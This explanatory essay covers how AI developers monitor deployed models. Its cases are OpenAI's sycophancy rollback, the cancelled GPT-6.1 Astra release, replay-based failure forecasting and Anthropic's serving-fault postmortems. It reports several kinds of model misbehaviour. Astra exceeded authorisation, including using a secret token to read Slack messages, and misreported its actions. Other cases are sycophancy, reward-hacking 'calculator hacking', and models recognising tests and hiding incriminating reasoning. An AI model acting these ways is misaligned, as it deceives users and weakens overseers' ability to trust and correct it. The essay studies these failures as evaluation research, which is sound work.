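- Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly because it did not require a different model.
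- On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

These dates can be read as a success for monitoring. OpenAI had a partial fix in place about three days after the first users got the update, and a full fix about two days later. By contrast, some hospitals were still running Epic's original sepsis model four years after researchers exposed its faults. OpenAI hosted the model itself, had the old version ready, and was willing to admit a mistake within days.

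A less flattering interpretation is that the public tested the update without having agreed to. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI gave them the update within about a day, before it had any data from the weekend. The company thanked "everyone who's spoken up", which suggests that complaints played a large part in revealing the problem. The rollback also could not help people who had already acted on the model's answers, for example about whether to leave a marriage.

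The second reading is more serious, because OpenAI could have responded just as fast after a much smaller release. A canary release to 1% of users would still have reached about five million people in a week, enough to produce complaints. But it would have helped only if staff had looked at something other than users' approval. The A/B test had already shown the update to a small group, and OpenAI took their approval as a reason to go ahead. Staff would have had to read samples of the conversations, where privacy rules allowed it, or ask users to describe what had changed.

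*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people caught ChatGPT flattering them when they checked its answers against other chatbots, search engines, books and earlier versions. Some pretended to be a different person and asked again. The study covers only people who had noticed the problem and chosen to discuss it, so it can't show how many others never noticed it.

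### What user approval can and cannot show

Thumbs ratings are useful when the user can judge the answer immediately. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, such as a refusal of a harmless request or code that doesn't run. Ratings are also reasonable evidence about length and tone, which are partly matters of taste.

User ratings are much less reliable when users can't yet tell whether the advice is good. Someone who hears that a poor business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and lose money on it a year later. Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If 99 users in 100 find the new tone slightly warmer and the other is encouraged in a paranoid belief, the average rating goes up, and that one user may have pressed thumbs-up too. Usage patterns are also hard to interpret, because a person who comes back more often may be getting more help or becoming dependent.

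In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with the business plan, where the user regrets the advice later, but it will help less when people stay satisfied with advice that is bad for them.

A developer can avoid the problem by examining the answers instead of the users' reactions. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy (excessive validation of how users want to see themselves), includes one such test. It takes disputes in which people ask whether they were in the wrong and presents each to the model twice, once from each side. A model that tells both parties they are not at fault has given contradictory answers, whatever the right verdict is.

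*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* used 1,591 such pairs. The ordinary persona cleared both sides in 25% of them, the mildly sycophantic persona in 41% and the strongly sycophantic one in 63%. Yet both sycophantic personas validated users 94% of the time. A developer that measured only validation would have missed the large difference between them, so a single sycophancy score isn't enough. GPT-4o also scored validation, so those figures depend on one model's judgement, whereas the two-sided test needs only the verdicts.

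Neither test shows whether people end up better off. That would take a study that follows users over time and compares them with people who used a different version or no chatbot.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that has since figured in lawsuits over chatbot harm. It promised several changes to its release process. The company has retired GPT-4o since then, but the promises applied to later models too, and the public evidence on them is mixed:

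- OpenAI said that it would treat faults of behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds to block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before wider use even inside the company, and OpenAI cancelled the next Astra model over deception and overstepping. Both examples concern what a model does when it acts on a user's behalf. Neither shows that OpenAI would block a launch over a chatbot's personality, which was the fault in April 2025.
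- It promised to make sycophancy tests part of the release process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, names no sycophancy test in its table of contents, though it does report tests of emotional reliance, a related problem. OpenAI may run sycophancy tests without publishing them. Outsiders can run their own, but they need to use the chat product as well as the programming interface, because *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the two can give different results for the same model.
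- It planned an opt-in trial phase for some releases, so that interested users could give feedback before launch. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, according to Neuronfeed. That is useful, but partners are not ordinary users who have opted in, and they may seldom ask a chatbot for personal advice.
- It promised better offline evaluations. OpenAI now estimates before release how often a model will produce disallowed content on requests that resemble real traffic, an approach related to what it calls deployment simulation. The August card also includes simulated users who keep a conversation going, which can expose faults that build up over many messages.
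- It said that it would announce even subtle updates and state their known limitations. In April 2025 it had not announced the update in advance, and its release notes said little. The August 2026 card names the May and June updates to the previous model, gives their scores, and reports where the new models do worse. This is a clear improvement, at least for the updates that get a card.

OpenAI also promised to give more weight to spot checks. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because they see neither the testers' remarks nor the decisions that follow.

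One result in the August card is hard to reconcile with the first promise. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy tripled, from 3.3% for the June version to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, because its experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

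OpenAI had some grounds for this. It had designed the simulated conversations to be difficult, so the failure rate in normal use should be far lower. This time the live experiments also measured bad responses, not just user satisfaction. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary traffic, so only a large experiment could detect an increase in bad replies, and OpenAI gave no sample size. In May 2025 OpenAI had promised that indirect measurements or testers' judgement would be enough to block a launch, even if users in an A/B test seemed happy. Simulated conversations are an indirect measurement. The company at least published the result, so outsiders can question the decision.

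### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than two months after the August update, OpenAI did block a launch. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

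*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. The two faults are worse together because a user can often undo an unauthorised action that the model reports honestly, but may never learn of one it leaves out.

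Approval ratings would probably have been a poor guide here too. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the need to find a line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. Stopping to ask at every obstacle is tiresome, so users may prefer a model that pushes through and then gives a false report, because they see a finished task and have no reason to look further.

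OpenAI had tests for these faults and acted on the results, which it had not been able to do for sycophancy in 2025. But the decision came the day before the company's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for this but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone. A competitor with the same test results might release its model, because having the best model on the market is worth a great deal of money. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A government assessor would still depend on the developer for access and much of the technical knowledge, but it would not lose customers by blocking a release, and it could hold every company to the same standard.

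After the cancellation, OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it tried to correct the faults. Jackson points out that outsiders have to take the company's word that it will do this without further breaches, after its agents had got into other organisations' systems during development.

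## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

Outsiders would depend less on a developer's word if the developer published, before each release, figures that later events could prove wrong. Tests on deliberately difficult prompts may show that a new model fails more often than the old one on hard cases, but they can't supply such figures because they don't show how often either model will fail in ordinary use.

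*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to forecast a model's failure rates. The researchers replayed real conversations with a new model in place of the old one, counted the failures, and compared the count with what happened after release.

### How the replay works

Suppose that someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form, and OpenAI now wants to test GPT-5.4. The replay keeps the conversation up to the third question, deletes GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and has GPT-5.4 answer instead. The user never sees the new answer. The full procedure has five steps:

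1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and cuts each conversation off just after the chosen message.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list and freezes the measurement, which means fixing the instructions for the *grader*, a model that labels each response. The share of responses that the grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
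5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on live traffic. It checks whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast came.

Without the freeze, a developer could adjust the grader after seeing the live results and make almost any forecast look good.

Call the new model *X*, the old model *Y* and the category of failure *c*. The forecast rate is

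*r*_c(*X* → *Y*) = *K* ÷ *N*,

where *N* is the number of replayed conversations from *Y*, and *K* is the number of *X*'s responses that the grader puts in category *c*. The realised rate, *r*_c(*X*), is the same share in live traffic once *X* is in use. The multiplicative error is the larger of two ratios:

max[*r*_c(*X* → *Y*) ÷ *r*_c(*X*), *r*_c(*X*) ÷ *r*_c(*X* → *Y*)].

The error is a ratio, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. For harassment, the replay method predicted that GPT-5.4 would break the rules in 36.5 of every 100,000 responses. The realised rate was 63.4, so the error was 63.4 ÷ 36.5, or about 1.7. A ratio suits rare failures better than a difference does. Forecasting 1 when the outcome is 10 is badly wrong and forecasting 300 when the outcome is 309 is excellent, but the difference is 9 in both cases. Because a count of zero could make the ratio infinite, the researchers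 used (*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1) instead of *K* ÷ *N*.

The replay covers only one response, so it can't show how the user would have reacted and may miss faults that build up over many messages. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. More than half came from a two-week period that began a week after GPT-5.4's release.

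For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The list does not include sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update in 2025. The closest categories are reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.

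The researchers excluded OpenAI employees, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. The main results therefore describe ordinary consumer chats and provide little evidence about use by businesses or programmers.

One model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the replays and the live traffic. This keeps the comparison fair but can hide grading errors. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will probably do so in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are far too low.

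### How good the forecasts were

Few developers publish forecasts that outsiders can check, but one was public from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's responses would not violate the harassment policy, equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. OpenAI expected the live rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations. The actual rate was higher, at 63.4 per 100,000, but still within a factor of 1.4 of the forecast.

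Williams and colleagues compared the replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI tests built from real requests that earlier models had handled badly. They looked at nine categories of forbidden content across three changes of model. In 13 cases, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model produced extremist content in response to its prompts. When the researchers included smaller changes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Nine of the 13 large changes came from earlier releases that the researchers studied in hindsight.

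The replay also had to compete with the assumption that nothing would change, so that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The researchers *preregistered* the hypothesis that the replay would do better, meaning that they filed it, with the scoring rule, before seeing the results. For a forecast rate *p* and a realised rate *q*, the score is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)].

A lower score is better. The score measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed the forecast, so a forecast near zero is penalised heavily if the failure turns out to be common.

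The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two-thirds of the time. The result therefore did not support the preregistered hypothesis.

The researchers filed their first set of forecasts in early March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them improved those methods' results.

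| Forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised in April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not clearly outperform either alternative. The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three rows, and they warn against treating the last row as confirmation.

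OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, argues that large changes matter most. GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by at least 1.5-fold in 11 categories, and the replay predicted the new rate better than an assumption of no change in 8 of them. It did better in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI has a point, because a developer that assumes no change will never anticipate one. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust. A forecast rise is a good reason to investigate before release, but it is weaker evidence of how large the rise will be.

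In the typical category, the rates also varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than they did from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI was changing system prompts. A developer that checks its forecast only once, shortly after release, may therefore be comparing it with an unusual fortnight.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking missed

The worst miss was on *calculator hacking*, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses ChatGPT's web search tool to do a calculation, then behaves as though it had run a search. A user who asks about monthly mortgage payments might get the right figure but wrongly believe that the model had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

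The replay-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer. It would also have been less misleading, because the forecast suggested that the problem had nearly disappeared when it had tripled. Without this category, the replay and the no-change assumption would have had almost the same preregistered score.

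To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as the tools and the software that generates responses. Comparing these replays with GPT-5.4's answers to GPT-5.2's conversations showed how much the change in users' requests mattered. The simulated surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the real surroundings perfectly, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

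Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replays with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. Their explanation is plausible for calculator hacking in particular, because misuse of a tool is likely to depend on how the tool is set up.

The method was better at discovering the fault than at forecasting its rate. When the researchers ran the automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it flagged calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have found the problem before users encountered it. This is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

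OpenAI has kept using the method. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the typical error was only 1.2-fold. The card forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of responses, up from 0.05%, an increase of about 200 per million. OpenAI judged this low enough to release the model. Its statistical threshold was loose enough that about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

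But OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. An unchecked forecast gives outsiders little more information than an ordinary test score. A developer can keep the old graders and settings until it has checked the forecasts it made with them, even while it improves the simulation.

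### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

OpenAI says on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should give models fewer clues that they are being tested, because real users wrote the requests.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished transcript was a test. They also had monitoring models search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people might grade or oversee it.

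| Measure | Ordinary tests | Replayed conversations | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0–26.8% | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover six groups of tests, from a mathematics competition to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. The copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on live traffic mainly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

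In live traffic, models were slightly more suspicious that they were being tested than they were in the replays. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, which happens more often in live use.

Coding agents are much harder to replay than chats. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls on files that have since changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, showing a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. At first the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. OpenAI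 then gave the simulator the original tool results, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Newer models' reasoning more often shows awareness of being tested. In September 2026 OpenAI reported replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

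This complicates an otherwise good result, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. The comparison doesn't rule out unstated awareness, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

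### How rare a failure the replay can detect

A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a failure occurs at a low rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *N* independent responses is about e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* equals ln 20, or about 3. So after *N* responses without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*N*. For the same reason, it takes about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure.

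If 100,000 responses contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per 100,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, that rate would mean 75,000 failures a day.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows what to look for. An unfamiliar fault that turns up once among hundreds of thousands of responses is easy to overlook, so Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. To meet that target, each kind has to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, which is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 in their sample of roughly 700,000 live responses. For a known fault, 100,000 responses give about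 the same limit.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's live traffic. That result is only as reliable as the assumption that a misbehaviour needs to appear just ten times for the audit to detect it, and the researchers' main evidence for that assumption is the discovery of calculator hacking.

OpenAI says the lowest failure rate its experiments can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, replaying a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of producing it even once. To find failures this rare, developers still need people and programs that deliberately try to provoke them.

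Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern self-harm, and that a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 2,000 of these and nowhere else. Its overall rate is one in 200,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 1,000 on self-harm and would probably contain no dangerous replies. If the developer instead replays 100,000 conversations about self-harm, it should see about 50 dangerous replies, or one in 2,000. Multiplying that rate by 1% gives the correct overall rate. However, the developer has to know where the danger lies, and a random sample is valuable because it doesn't require this.

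### Replaying public conversations

OpenAI can replay its users' conversations, but outside researchers normally can't get them. Sheahan and Carroll, who both worked on the main study, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which its creators collected by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published.

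The old conversations predicted failure rates better than one might expect. In the main study, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replays at a rate similar to that in live use, although the conversations long predated the model.

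The forecasts were much less accurate for faults connected with tools and long tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered closest to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Conversations this short provide little evidence about how an agent will behave when it works for hours in someone's files.

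Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the deception-related categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. The error increased more for some faults. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence may exist only in the reasoning.

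Companies don't share private conversations with one another, but public data lets researchers compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents test conversations. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, o3. A judge from another company would have been a better check.

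### The privacy cost

OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details before the replays, and it published only aggregate results. These measures reduce the risk to users but don't remove it. A rare illness, a small town and an unusual job can together identify a person even after their name is removed, and an automatic filter may miss the combination. People who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models may also not have expected an unreleased model to answer an old message about their divorce. But the same permission covers training, which arguably intrudes more because a model can memorise its training text, whereas a replay doesn't change the model.

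Storing conversations may be the larger risk. A developer has to keep them in order to replay them, and a data breach or a court order can expose them. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. If so, a developer could reduce this risk by deleting its replay data after a few weeks, with little loss of accuracy.

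Accuracy and privacy conflict over which users' conversations to include. People who opt out or use Temporary Chats may well be those with the most sensitive things to discuss, so a forecast that leaves them out could misjudge failure rates in conversations about self-harm or mental health. But including them would break a promise to them. The developer can instead state whom it left out, as OpenAI did, and cover those subjects with invented conversations.

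WildChat's users gave clearer consent but have much less privacy, since anyone can read their conversations and see their state, country and scrambled IP address. People who know that strangers will read their chats probably also hold back. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to build newer public collections with users' consent and check them against private data.

An outside auditor could also write the graders and have the developer run them on private conversations, so that only the counts leave the company. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the developer sampled the conversations fairly.

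## How hidden quality faults in Claude were found and repaired

A replay before release can't catch a fault that enters the service afterwards. Anthropic's model Claude had such faults in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. The model's weights never changed, but the software around them did, and some users got noticeably worse answers. Both times, users complained for weeks before Anthropic published a *postmortem*, an engineers' account of what failed, why, and what they will do differently. The two postmortems are unusually detailed, but they are the company's own accounts, and outsiders can check only parts of them.

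### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own software, so a fault may affect only some customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults of this kind.

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a *context window* (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, and a routing error sent them about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. Those requests got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, and the misrouted share rose, peaking at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one person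 could get poor answers for a whole conversation while others were unaffected. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. By 16 September it had finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms and Google's, but not on Amazon's.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect that many people because heavy users send many requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8% per request, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a 33% chance of at least one misroute.

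The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its Google chips. A setting meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. It has since added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process.

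Anthropic's first public notice, preserved in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), appeared on 29 August. In it, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, and that engineers had rolled back that model and were doing the same for Opus 4. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so this was probably the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output for four days after Anthropic had begun rolling back the Opus models. Engineers who find a fault in shared software should check every model that runs on it before they finish repairing the first.

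### The workaround that hid a deeper fault

The third fault started with a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude on Google chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which it should always pick that token. They added a workaround that avoided the symptom and later traced the cause to rounding. The model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed.

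As a simplified example, suppose one step calculates the highest probability as 0.7512, while another step, which uses fewer digits, records the same token's probability as 0.75. If the program then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.7512, it discards the most probable one.

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released code that corrected the mismatch. Engineers also removed the workaround because the cause seemed to be gone. But Claude also used *approximate top-k*, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens without sorting them all. This method should make mistakes only among the least likely of those tokens, where they hardly matter. A separate compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, which the workaround had masked for about eight months.

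The deeper fault was very hard to isolate because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and could come or go depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. User reports then suggested that Opus 3 was affected, and Anthropic rolled it back on 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. They also switched to the exact method after finding that it no longer slowed the service much.

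Anthropic might have prevented the mistake by treating the removal of the workaround as a separate change. The engineers could have released the rounding fix with the workaround still in place, then removed the workaround on a few servers and compared the tokens selected on those servers with those selected by the exact method, across many batch sizes. A better record of why Anthropic had added the workaround would not have prevented the mistake, because the company already knew the reason.

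Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, automate this kind of comparison. They collected 90 errors in two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that made answers worse without any error message. In one case, the score of Google's model Gemma 3 on a benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. EKKA runs the same input through the suspect program and a slower, trusted one, and computes a ratio at each stage of the model:

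*R* = ‖*X*_T − *Y*‖ ÷ ‖*X*_R − *Y*‖.

Here *X*_T is the suspect program's result, *X*_R is the trusted program's result at the same low precision, and *Y* is the trusted program's result at full precision. The bars measure the size of the difference. If *R* is near 1, rounding can explain the error. The first stage at which *R* jumps and stays high is the likely source of the fault. On a set of real errors, EKKA's first diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases, at an average cost of about $30. EKKA has to reproduce an error to trace it, so it might miss a fault that disappears under debugging tools.

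### The arithmetic of a diluted fault

Anthropic's routine evaluations caught none of these faults. The misrouted requests were too few to change an average score much. For example, if Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks but at only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server, and 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by 0.008 × 20 points, or 0.16 points, to 79.84%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many samples it takes to detect a difference between two models. For two separate groups of tasks, it reduces to

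*n* = (*z*_{α/2} + *z*_β)² × (*V*_A + *V*_B) ÷ δ²,

where *n* is the number of samples in each group, δ is the difference in success rates, and *V*_A and *V*_B are the variances of a single result in each group. The *z* terms set the risk of error. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real drop, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. A task with an 80% success rate has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the other group's is almost the same, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0016², or about 980,000.

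| Share of tested requests affected | Average success rate | Samples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.84% | about 980,000 |
| 16% | 76.8% | about 2,450 |
| 100% | 60% | about 80 |

Because the formula squares the difference, a fault that affects 20 times as many requests can be detected with 1/400 as many samples. No ordinary benchmark that averaged over all traffic could have found the routing error in early August, but by 31 August one of moderate size could have.

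As the last row suggests, testing each group of servers separately would require fewer tasks. If Anthropic had sent about 80 ordinary tasks to the long-context servers and another 80 to the normal ones, it would probably have detected a 20-point gap on the first day. The company already had the mathematics, since Miller worked there when he published the formula, nine months before the fault.

Engineers can also detect smaller drops in quality without using more prompts. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) run identical prompts on the old and new versions and look only at those where the result changes. Suppose each version gets about half of 10,000 prompts right, and 1,000 results change, 540 from right to wrong and 460 from wrong to right. If the new version were no worse, about 500 should change in each direction. Accuracy has fallen by only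 0.8 points, but chance would produce a result at least this bad only about 0.6% of the time. An engineer who compared the two averages as if they came from different prompts would calculate that chance as 13% and probably ignore the drop. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could confirm losses as small as 0.3%.

Pairing helps less when a fault affects a random 0.8% of requests. If a tenth of the answers change between runs even without the fault, the test still needs about 300,000 prompts.

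The same arithmetic limits canary releases, which Anthropic was already using. If engineers grade 10,000 requests from the canary group and 10,000 from everyone else, they can reliably detect a drop of about 1.6 points or more. A fault as severe as the one in the example would have to affect 8% of the canary group's requests to cause a drop that large. Canaries work much better when a program can count the symptom without knowing the right answer, as with crashes or Thai characters in English text.

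Engineers can also cheaply monitor the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. These checks show that a model's output has changed but not whether its answers are worse, so engineers can use them to decide when to run the expensive tests.

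### Why complaints didn't settle the matter sooner

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's evaluations detected it, but their reports were hard to interpret because the symptoms and their frequency varied by platform, and many users saw none. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routing change, but Anthropic admits that it didn't immediately connect the two.

Some scepticism about complaints was reasonable. Willison wrote at the time that reports of a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Answers vary at random, so any user can get several bad ones in a row. In 2026 a commenter described asking Claude several times to plan the same small app, with the same settings, and getting results that ranged from beautiful to useless.

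The fault was also harder to detect because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished task may record a success even when a user watched Claude go wrong and start again. Counting the wasted steps would have been more revealing.

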